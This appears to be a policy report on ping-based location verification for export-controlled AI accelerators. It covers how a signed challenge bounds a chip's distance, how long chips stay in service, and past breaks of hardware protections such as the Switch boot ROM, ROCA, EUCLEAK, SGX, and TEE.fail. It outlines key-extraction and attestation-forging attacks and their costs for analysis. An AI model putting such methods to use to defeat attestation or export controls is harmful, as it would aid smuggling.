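# How long hardened location verification on AI chips can last

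## How does a chip prove where it is, and what must stay secret?

Location verification means checking from outside that an AI chip is where its owner says it is. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI workloads, mainly the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centers. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries, and smugglers make a business of evading the restrictions. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country like Malaysia imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China in batches ranging from a handful to 10,000. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls,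 has few ways of detecting this.

The leading remedy is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Brass and Aarne (2024) set out the current version of the proposal in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and estimated that chip designers could add it in software for under $1 million. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also include the cost of the landmark network, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still small compared with the profits of the big chip companies. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own.

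Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors, Udinmwen reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would write location verification into law. Experts disagree about how effective it would be. Avellar and Grunewald rate the ping-based method as highly effective. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that pings backed by physical inspections are the most robust and feasible option, but with significant shortcomings that have received too little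 attention.

One difficulty is how long the chip must protect a secret from its owner. Location verification is meant to check the owner's claims about where the chip is, and it works only as long as the owner cannot get at the secret inside. The owner may have the chip for five years or more.

### One check, step by step

The check relies on a digital signature. The chip holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone may know the matching public key. Only a holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, while anyone with the public key can test one. A single check then goes like this:

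1. The landmark server draws a long random number, the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature against the chip's public key.
4. If the signature is good, the server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be unpredictable. If an owner could guess it, the chip could sign the answer in advance, and a computer beside the server could send that answer when the challenge arrived.

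Nvidia's chips already do most of this. They support attestation, in which a device signs a statement proving its identity and which firmware (the chip's low-level software) it runs. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a procedure in which the verifier's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and the GPU returns it in a signed report. Nvidia's attestation service keeps a record of the number for 24 hours so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The procedure does not time the reply. As *5G CATS* (2026) points out, it establishes which chip replied and in what state, but not where the chip is.

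Most accelerators cannot run a network protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine has to carry the messages. A design note with no named author, which builds on Brass and Aarne's work and is also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore concludes that this processor may relay what the accelerator signs but must never be able to copy the accelerator's credentials.

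### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. That is 200 km per millisecond. Brass and Aarne write the bound as D = 200 × T, where D is the greatest possible distance in kilometers and T the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The server's clock measures the round trip, which covers the distance twice, so with R for the round-trip time:

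D = 200 × (R ÷ 2) = 100 × R

Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows at most about 100 km between the server and the chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 400 km of the server. China is more than 1,500 km away, so the chip is not there. If the reply had taken 30 milliseconds, the radius would be 3,000 km, which includes much of southern China, and the check could not show whether the chip was in China.

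Nearly everything that happens on the way delays the reply and widens the circle. The chip needs time to sign, and internet traffic often takes an indirect route. Brass and Aarne traced a packet from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, against about 7,500 km in a straight line. They also found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which are relatively close together. With that delay, the formula places the chip within 35,600 km, a radius that covers the whole Earth. The design note's remedy is to ping many times (20 is typical) and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a message down.

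*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that whoever operates the machine can add delay but cannot reduce it below the physical travel time, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far. Brass and Aarne suggest a hard cutoff, a set number of milliseconds beyond which the regulator treats the location as unproven. A cutoff only makes sense if landmark servers are close to the data centers they check, and it works badly near borders. Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, which corresponds to one millisecond of delay. A private fiber line between them would remove much of the ordinary internet delay that might reveal that a chip is across the border, and Brass and Aarne estimate that one would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

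A cautious regulator could set a stricter bound by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, since a radio link can carry a signal faster than fiber. This allows 150 km per millisecond of round trip. Nobody can cheat this bound, because no signal can travel faster. But many chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail the check, perhaps more than half on Brass and Aarne's rough estimate.

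The landmark servers are also targets, because someone who controls one can falsify its clock. But the operator can inspect, move or replace a server at any time, which no one can do with a chip in somebody else's data center.

### Why the clock is not enough

Timing a reply measures the distance to whatever sent it. If replies were unsigned, any computer near the landmark could reply in the accelerator's place. Requiring a signature made with a private key locked inside the accelerator forces the challenge to travel to the accelerator and back, so the measured time includes that round trip.

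If someone copies the key, a cheap computer near the landmark server can use the copy to reply within a millisecond while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. The signature is valid, so the server cannot distinguish this reply from a real one, and the accelerator never needs to contact the server again. Better clocks and more landmarks would not help, because the timing correctly measures the distance to the computer holding the copy, not to the accelerator.

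Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that attest their own location. Brass and Aarne assume that the chip can keep its key secret from adversaries. They explain in detail how to establish a chip's location, but leave most questions about protecting the key to later research. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, doubt that chips can keep the key secret and propose identifying GPUs by physical fingerprints instead.

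The most obvious attack is to copy the key, but an owner could also alter the firmware that controls what the key signs. The altered firmware might make the chip certify a second key stored in another machine, which would have the same result as copying the first. The protections therefore have to keep the key secret and control which code can use it.

### The layers of protection

The table lists the layers from the bottom up. Each electronic layer depends on those beneath it, and an enclosure, if there is one, surrounds them all.

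| Layer | What it does | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Device root key | A secret in the chip's fuses, from which the chip's identity derives | No |
| Boot ROM | The first code the chip runs, which starts the chain of checks on later code | No |
| Signed firmware | Runs the chip's internal functions, attestation among them | Yes, if the owner installs an update |
| Attestation key | Signs the chip's attestations | In principle, but the device root key or its certificate must vouch for any new one |
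| Manufacturer's certificate | Confirms that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine device | Yes, the manufacturer can revoke or reissue it, though the key beneath stays the same |
| Enclosure, if there is one | Shows signs of tampering or reacts to it | Only by physical work on the machine |

Fuses are microscopic links in a chip that the factory sets permanently. Nertney writes that Nvidia burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. This private key is the device root key in the table. Destroying the copies is sensible because if Nvidia kept them all in a database, a single theft could expose every chip's key.

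The H100 signs attestations with a separate attestation key, not its identity key. It generates the attestation key at each full reset and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. One or more intermediate certificates link the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. A verifier follows this chain up to the root and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of the certificates in it. The chip runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and its hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

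Older chips have fewer of these layers. According to Nertney, the V100 introduced firmware authentication, the T4 added firmware encryption, and the Ampere generation added an external controller that checks whether firmware is still valid. Nvidia first offered full confidential computing, the feature it assembled these layers for, with Hopper, the H100's generation. Owners can update an old chip's firmware, but an update can't add missing circuits.

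Outsiders have trouble judging how well the layers hold up. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the system together from scattered and incomplete disclosures. Its experiments could instrument only the GPU's kernel module, because no other component is open source, and it offers reasoned speculation about the parts they could not reach. It still identifies security weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia. Any forecast of how long the protections will last starts from similarly partial knowledge.

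### What Nvidia promises, and what "hardened" adds

Confidential computing protects a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's version covers software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, rollback of software to an older version, replay of old data, and "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into the connections around the GPU to read the traffic. They place "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. Nvidia's 2023 paper on the H100 set the same boundary.

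For a cloud customer, this is a reasonable exclusion, because the operator has a reputation to protect and usually little to gain from dismantling a GPU to read one tenant's data. In location verification, however, the suspect owns the chip, can keep it in a laboratory for as long as the work takes, and can afford to ruin a few. Extracting a key with expensive laboratory equipment is the attack that a well-funded smuggler would have most reason to try, and Nvidia does not promise to prevent it.

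No hardware can stop an owner from unplugging a chip or blocking its messages, so a regulator has to treat missing replies as grounds for investigation.

Hardening means designing a chip so that its secrets are harder to extract or its firmware is harder to alter, even for someone who holds the chip. Some measures are tamper-evident: interference leaves visible signs, which helps only if someone checks for them. Others are tamper-responsive: they erase the secrets or disable the device. Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. It would be part of a larger design with a secure processor next to the accelerator. They think engineers could develop one version of this design in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

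According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), location verification needs only a device that can reliably attest to its own identity, not the whole of that design. The paper adds that better physical protection of the identity key would make location verification much more trustworthy than anything built on today's features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes robust anti-tamper techniques as essential against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and lists them among the problems that still need research.

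How much hardening is enough depends on the opponent. Brass and Aarne borrow a three-step scale. On this scale, basic security is enough against companies that would hate to be caught. Covert adversaries, such as well-funded shell companies, require exceptionally secure hardware or software, and a state that does not mind being caught requires provable security. The proposal falls short of that last standard, and they concede that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around it. They still defend it, arguing that it would catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the rest.

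### One chip or every chip

The damage from a broken protection depends heavily on whether the break extends to other chips. In a single-chip compromise, an attacker extracts one chip's key and can fake only that chip's location. Each H100 has its own key, so the attacker must repeat the extraction for a second chip. A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every chip of the same design.

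If an attack costs F to develop and c to carry out on each chip, the average cost over N chips is F ÷ N + c. As an example with invented prices, a laboratory extraction might cost $200,000 to develop and $40,000 per chip, while a class break might cost $5 million to develop and $100 per chip. For ten chips, the extraction averages $60,000 per chip and the class break $500,100. For 10,000 chips, the extraction still averages $40,020, which may be more than a chip is worth to a smuggler, while the class break averages $600. Unique keys therefore protect against large-scale smuggling only while c stays high. A physical laboratory attack can become close to a class break if somebody makes it quick and cheap to repeat.

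The layers differ in how many chips a breach exposes and how easily it can be repaired. A stolen device root key exposes one chip. A flaw in signed firmware exposes every chip that runs it, but the manufacturer can issue a fix. Theft of the manufacturer's signing keys would be worse than either, since the thief could approve firmware or certify nonexistent devices. A serious flaw in the boot ROM is the hardest to repair because every chip of the design carries the same code and no update can replace it. Such a flaw can also go unnoticed for years, so a design that looked sound when sold may fail late in its working life, after all the chips have been delivered.

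## How long does a data-center accelerator stay in use?

A flaw found in a chip's eighth year matters only if someone still runs the chip. It is hard to say whether anyone will, partly because a chip's "lifetime" can mean four things: the years over which its owner depreciates it, the years until it breaks, the years until it earns less than it costs to run, and the years for which governments care where it is. The protections have to hold until the chip is no longer worth running or no longer controlled, whichever comes first, but most published figures are for the depreciation period.

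### What the accounts assume

A company that buys $1 billion of servers spreads the cost over their useful life, recording part of it each year as depreciation. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts the annual depreciation at $333 million with a three-year life and about $167 million with a six-year life. The company pays the full price on the first day either way, but the longer life raises reported profit in the early years.

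Sean lists the useful lives that four giant buyers and CoreWeave, a neocloud, give for their servers in their latest annual reports. Microsoft's last change to its servers' useful life appears in its earlier filings, which Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes.

| Company | Server life in the accounts | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | Cut from six to five for that equipment, January 2025 |
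| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in the latest report |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most servers, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six, July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five, January 2023 |

Depreciating servers over three or four years used to be common, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). Amazon has changed its estimate the most. It raised the useful life from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, and the 2024 change cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. In 2025 it returned some of the equipment to five years, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI, as quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its useful lives on the same day, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion,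 according to its annual report, also quoted by Hudson Labs. Microsoft has not changed the useful life of its servers since 2022. The extension it announced in July 2026, from 15 years to 25, applies to data centers and office buildings.

These numbers are weaker evidence about accelerators than they look. None of the companies reports GPUs separately, so the six years also cover ordinary servers and network equipment, which may age differently. Cooper explains that under the accounting rules, useful life means how long the company itself expects to use the equipment. A cloud company that plans to sell its GPUs after three years could correctly give them a three-year life, even if the buyer then runs them for five more.

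### Few accelerators break

The most widely quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, Meta logged 419 unplanned stoppages. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused another 72. Over a year, those 220 stoppages would amount to about nine per hundred GPUs, which people often repeat as a 9% failure rate. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs. Most memory errors go away once the GPU stops using the bad part of its memory and restarts.

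Counts of cards that operators actually replaced are much lower. The Delta cluster at NCSA, a supercomputing center in Illinois, ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced six cards in all. Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, which implies that four A100s and two H100s were replaced. With only two H100 replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year.

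If the annual failure rate is 0.82% and stays constant, about 95% of H100s will still work after six years. At 3% a year, 83% would still work, and even at the misread 9%, more than half would.

The constant failure rate is the weakest assumption, because hardware can fail more often as it wears out, and 146 days of data can't show how often it fails in year six. The best evidence on aging comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory error that the chip can detect but not correct. This is only one kind of fault, and the V100 draws much less power than an H100. Still, failure rates would have to rise a great deal before most accelerators were retired because they broke rather than for economic reasons.

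Chip failures make smuggling harder for the regulator to detect. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, an annual failure rate of 0.82% means about 820 genuine failures a year. A failed chip stops responding to the landmark server, and so does a chip that someone has smuggled out and reported as dead. Unless owners have to hand over dead cards or prove they were destroyed, smugglers can hide a fair number of chips among the genuine failures.

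### When running the chip stops paying

Cloud providers have kept old GPUs in service for many years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, which by Zeoli's count was nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, at eight years, and both clouds dropped the K80 at about seven. Neither company retired these GPUs because they had stopped working.

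Those ages are measured from the design's launch, not the card's purchase, so they overstate how long a typical card works for its first owner. For example, a V100 that Azure bought two years after launch had served at most six years when Azure retired it. The ages are a better guide to how long a design stays in use, which matters more for security.

The purchase price has little effect on whether an owner keeps a chip running, because the money is already spent. As an invented example, customers rent an accelerator in its sixth year for $0.90 an hour, 70% of the time, which brings in about $5,500 a year. Power, cooling, space and repairs cost $2,000 a year. The owner clears $3,500 a year by leaving it on, whether the chip cost $10,000 or $40,000. Switching it off would make sense only if the rent fell to about 33 cents an hour.

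But an operator may have run out of power or space. If a new accelerator in the same slot would net $9,000 a year after covering its purchase price, the operator should replace the old one, even though it still works and makes money. Someone with spare electricity can then use the old one and still earn the $3,500.

So retirement depends a lot on the market. On the July 2026 call, Microsoft also said that customers still wanted more cloud capacity than it had. A shortage like that gives operators a good reason to keep old chips in use, while a glut would give them reason to retire chips sooner.

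### Is six years too long?

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks the big technology companies assume their accelerators will last too long. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and has called the practice a common fraud. Skeptics of the six-year figure tend to favor about three years. They worry because each new generation does the same work for less money, which lowers what an owner can charge for the old one. Sean's test is whether a GPU can earn back its cost in billed hours before that happens.

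Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Companies with different plans for replacing equipment can in good faith assume different useful lives, and one that assumes too long a life will eventually have to record higher depreciation or a loss on equipment it retires early. When Amazon cut its estimate to five years, it also took charges of about $920 million for retiring equipment early. Cooper concedes that depreciation in the early years may be too low, but attributes this to US accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate an asset's major components separately.

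Zeoli's view is between the two. A GPU earns most of its money early, so depreciating it by the same amount every year overstates current profits, even if six years is a good estimate of how long it will be in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. He distinguishes a chip's value to its owner's business from the cost of buying the same amount of computing today. When that cost falls quickly, a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running.

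The dispute is mostly about how fast accelerators lose value, which is much weaker evidence of when their owners will stop using them. An accelerator that was a terrible investment does the same calculations as one that was a good investment. Burry could be right about the full $176 billion and the chips could still be running in year seven, perhaps with a new owner who bought them cheaply. A fast fall in value is a problem for investors, but it gives a regulator little assurance that the chips will soon be out of use.

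A better reason for doubt is that nobody has yet observed a very large fleet of AI accelerators over its full service life. Microsoft's annual report shows that its servers, network equipment and software had cost $132.8 billion by June 2025 and $215.9 billion by June 2026, so at least 38% of the 2026 total, by cost, was less than a year old. The K80, P100 and V100 belonged to a smaller industry with slower turnover, and today's chips may not stay in use for as long or as short a time as they did. Six years seems a fair middle estimate for an accelerator's service life, but anyone designing protections should also consider what happens if it is nine.

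### How long governments care

Export controls, unlike depreciation schedules, don't set an end date based on a chip's age. The US rules define controlled chips mainly by their technical performance, which doesn't fall as a chip gets older. A chip leaves the controlled list when the government raises the threshold or changes its policy, which could happen next year or never. Controls can also begin after a chip is already in use. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and the United States restricted it in 2022.

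A buyer who can't legally get new chips will compare an old one with whatever is available locally, and may still want it after American cloud companies no longer do, even though newer chips are better. A few hundred old accelerators may not be a concern, but tens of thousands might be, especially if the buyer has cheap electricity.

Nobody can know in 2026 what the control threshold will be in 2034, so a prudent designer would assume that a chip stays sensitive for as long as it is useful to someone.

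### The second owner

The company that buys an accelerator may not be the only one to use it. Resale is normal, and the accounting rules allow for it. Cooper notes that a company intending to dispose of its equipment after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. It is unclear how many AI chips are resold. Rajgopal describes the used market as thin, with prices that swing as the market moves between shortage and glut, and companies like Meta never sell their chips. If Burry's side is right about falling values, more chips will reach that market, and sooner.

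Location verification is harder when a chip is resold than when its first owner keeps it for a long time. The chip moves, so somebody has to register its new address and make sure a landmark server is nearby. A manufacturer can require its direct customers to run a verification tool, as Nvidia is doing with neoclouds, but it has far less leverage over a company that bought ten-year-old servers from a liquidator and may never have dealt with the manufacturer. The protections inside the chip therefore matter most after resale, when they are also oldest. The chip's firmware may also no longer be maintained by then.

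### Why the design must outlast the chip

All the chips of one model share a design, and the manufacturer fixes the unchangeable parts of it, such as the boot ROM, well before the first sale. It then sells the model for some years. The protections have to survive from the day the design is fixed until the last chip retires, so the periods add up:

time to market + years on sale + service life

Suppose a manufacturer finalizes a chip design in 2026, sells the chips from 2028 to 2030, and each chip stays in use for six years.

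| Year | What happens | Age of the design | Time attackers have had the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The manufacturer fixes the design | 0 years | None |
| 2028 | First chip sold | 2 years | None |
| 2030 | Last chip sold | 4 years | 2 years |
| 2034 | First chips retire | 8 years | 6 years |
| 2036 | Last chips retire | 10 years | 8 years |

Each chip is used for six years, but its design has to resist attack for ten, because customers are still buying the chip in 2030, when its protections are already four years old. Attackers can buy the chip and take it apart for the last eight of those ten years, so by 2030 they have been studying it for two.

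The date of a class break matters a lot. If researchers find a boot ROM flaw in 2029, the manufacturer may be able to fix the chips it hasn't yet made, at some cost and delay. If they find it in 2031, every chip will have left the factory, and the fleet will have three to five years of service left.

Eight years from first sale to last retirement is in line with the seven to nine years after which cloud providers retired the K80, V100 and P100. Those figures exclude any later use by a second owner, so ten years may be a low estimate of how long the design has to last. It would have to last thirteen years, until 2039, if the service life is nine years, and seven years if it is three, as the skeptics estimate. If the manufacturer reuses the same security circuits in its next model, as it might well do to save work, those circuits have to last until the last of that model's chips is retired.

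## How long have comparable hardware protections lasted?

There is no long record of smugglers trying to extract keys from AI accelerators, so the evidence has to come from other devices that are meant to protect a secret from whoever holds them. Game consoles are the obvious example, because the maker locks them against copied games but the owner has the console at home, with tools and as much time as they need to break the lock. Security keys, bank modules and server processors are meant to offer similar protection.

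The table lists ten of these devices. Each date is for the first public break that gave attackers the device's keys or control over something the maker meant to keep locked. Lesser flaws often came earlier.

| Device and first sale | First serious public break | What attackers gained | Cost of the attack | Did a fix reach devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 bank module, 1997 | 2001, after 4 years (software only) | Customers' keys | About $1,000 | Yes |
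| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | January 2010, after 3 years | The hypervisor, then Sony's signing keys | Mostly labor | In part |
| Infineon's RSA key generator, 2012 or earlier | October 2017, after about 5 years | Private keys | About $20,000 per 2048-bit key | In some products |
| Xbox One, November 2013 | March 2026, after 12 years | Control from the boot ROM up | Custom equipment, millions of trial runs | No |
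| Intel SGX, 2015 | August 2018, after 3 years | Attestation keys | Software only | Yes |
| Nintendo Switch, March 2017 | April 2018, after 13 months | Control from the boot ROM up | A few dollars | No |
| AMD's secure processor in EPYC servers, June 2017 | August 2019, after 2 years | Keys that prove the chip's identity | Software only | Yes, but owners could undo it |
| YubiKey 5, September 2018 | September 2024, after 6 years | Private keys | About $11,000 | No |
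| Nvidia CMP 170HX, 2021 | June 2026, after about 5 years | Locked computing power and memory | Software only | An owner can decline any update |
| Intel TDX, January 2023 | October 2025, after under 3 years | Attestation keys | Under $1,000 | No |

### Consoles

The Nintendo Switch is the most worrying case for a chip designer. It uses an Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1, and in April 2018 two groups of hackers published a flaw in that processor's boot ROM. The attack cost a few dollars and worked on every Switch then in use. Nintendo had sold 17.8 million of them by the end of March. No update could fix those consoles, so Nintendo could only correct the flaw in ones it hadn't made yet. Nvidia had been selling the Tegra X1 in other products since 2015, which means customers had the flawed chip for about three years before anyone published the flaw.

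A mobile chip from 2015 is weak evidence about the boot ROM of an H100, but it shows that an experienced designer can ship this kind of mistake in a product that millions of people want to break into.

Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted longer, partly because Sony at first let owners install Linux, which gave the most skilled hobbyists much of what they wanted. Sony dropped the feature from a new model in September 2009. Four months later the hacker George Hotz got past the console's hypervisor, the software that sits beneath the operating system and limits what it can do. Sony then removed Linux from the older consoles as well. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a number in its signatures that should have been random each time, which let outsiders calculate the company's private signing keys. Anyone with those keys could approve software as if they were Sony.

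Sony switched to new keys in later firmware, but it couldn't change the earliest boot code in the consoles it had already sold. The hackers argued that the protection's lifetime should be measured from the removal of Linux, because few capable people had tried to break it before then. Measured that way, it lasted months rather than three years.

Microsoft's Xbox One is the best counterexample. It went on sale in November 2013, and its boot ROM held until March 2026, when researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says Gaasedelen faced a boot ROM with only about 19 KB of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily, no working debug connections, and random delays that made attacks harder to time. Bliss physically interferes with the chip while it starts up. Finding reliable settings took millions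 of trial runs, and even with them an attempt succeeds about once in 10,000.

*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays Gaasedelen's account that the attack lets an owner run unsigned code at every level, opens up the security processor, and cannot be patched. It also notes that reset glitching, which hackers would have tried first, wasn't possible on the Xbox One. Reset glitching had broken the Xbox 360, so Microsoft had evidently learned from the earlier console.

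TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. Those limits would reassure a regulator less than they reassure Microsoft. Someone playing copied games needs the attack to work every time the console starts, but a smuggler copying a key needs it to work only once per chip and can leave a machine to make 10,000 attempts unattended.

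The console's protections lasted twelve years, longer than most accelerators will stay in use. A mass-market chip can therefore resist attacks by hostile owners for that long, but it is harder to say how much of this was due to the design. Fewer people had a strong reason to break the console because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee from 2016, and many of its games also came out for PCs.

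### Chips with certificates

Buyers of security hardware usually rely on certification, in which an independent laboratory tests the product against a standard. Infineon's secure elements, small chips used mainly to store cryptographic keys, were extensively certified.

In October 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published ROCA, a flaw in the code that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a common signature and encryption scheme. Anyone could calculate a private key from the matching public key without touching the chip. This took about $40 of rented computing on average for a 1024-bit key and about $20,000 for a 2048-bit key. Infineon's customers had been shipping the flawed code since 2012 at the latest, in laptops' security chips, login devices and some 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Some of these products could take an update and generate new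 keys, but others needed replacing.

For an identity card, $20,000 is a lot of money. For an accelerator that sells for $30,000 it might be a reasonable business expense.

EUCLEAK concerned a different part of Infineon's code. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, recovered a private key from a YubiKey 5, a popular login device, with about $11,000 of equipment. An attacker needs to hold the device for a while, which makes it hard to attack someone else's YubiKey but is no obstacle to an attacker who owns the device. According to Roche, the weakness had survived 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. Yubico, the maker, had already moved new devices to other code, but nobody can update the firmware on devices it had already sold.

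*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". For example, it reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores a computer's cryptographic keys, despite its high security certification.

Hardware with the strictest certificate has a better record. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. At Level 4, its top grade, a module must detect an attempt to get inside from any direction and erase its secrets. IBM's 4758, a card that banks used to protect customers' PINs, reached Level 4 in 1998. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University got keys out of it with about $1,000 of equipment by attacking IBM's banking software, which the certificate didn't cover. IBM fixed the software. There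 is no well-known public case of anyone getting through the enclosure of the 4758 or its successors.

That is 28 years without a known physical break, over several redesigns. But the 4758's usual owners were banks, which want their own modules to stay secure, and hobbyists rarely get hold of one. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that whenever the security community got hold of a hardware security module, it broke the guarantees. Their paper uses that term for a region of a chip set aside for security, so the remark may not apply to IBM's enclosures. Still, it suggests that IBM's record is good partly because its modules are hard to get.

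### Server processors

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV let a server processor run code privately and attest to it. SGX, the oldest, protects a small part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others. These features are closer to an accelerator's protections than a console's are, because they are meant to produce signed statements that a distant verifier will accept.

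In August 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted the attestation keys from Intel's SGX using only software. Intel repaired the flaw with an update and issued new keys. AMD depends on a small secure processor inside each main processor. In 2019, a team in Berlin extracted the keys that prove a chip's identity from first-generation EPYC servers. AMD had a patch, but a dishonest owner could undo it because the hardware still accepted the older, flawed firmware. In 2021, members of the same team used a physical attack to break the secure processor in all three EPYC generations then on sale, and no firmware update could prevent it.

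New flaws continue to appear. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that bypasses the secure processor's start-up checks on AMD servers and lets the operator forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a separate flaw that exposes the data of protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

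### The memory-bus attacks

Servers keep their memory in removable modules, and confidential computing encrypts the data that goes into them. An interposer is a small circuit board placed between a module and the processor to read or disturb the traffic. Within one month in the fall of 2025, university researchers published three attacks that used homemade interposers.

The first two came out on September 30. For WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built an interposer from second-hand electronics for under $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key, as reported in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. This took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The other attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities. Its board cost less than 50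 euros, worked against both Intel and AMD servers, and bypassed the fixes both companies had issued for an attack by the same team a year earlier.

Both attacks needed DDR4, an older type of memory. Four weeks later, on October 28, the Georgia Tech and Purdue group disclosed TEE.fail, which does the same to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a setup that again cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000. The researchers took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5, then its latest design. Intel told them that it could not change the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

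Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. It adds that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD responded in the same way, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Like Nvidia's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks, this position suits cloud customers but not a regulator who suspects the server's owner.

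#### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, without forging a GPU attestation. A customer who rents a confidential GPU relies on two signed statements, one from the server's main processor and one from the GPU. The protected virtual machine on the main processor links the two. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to fake the first statement. They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran the work without protection.

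They did not extract a GPU's key. The Nvidia statement was real, and the GPU that signed it kept its secret throughout.

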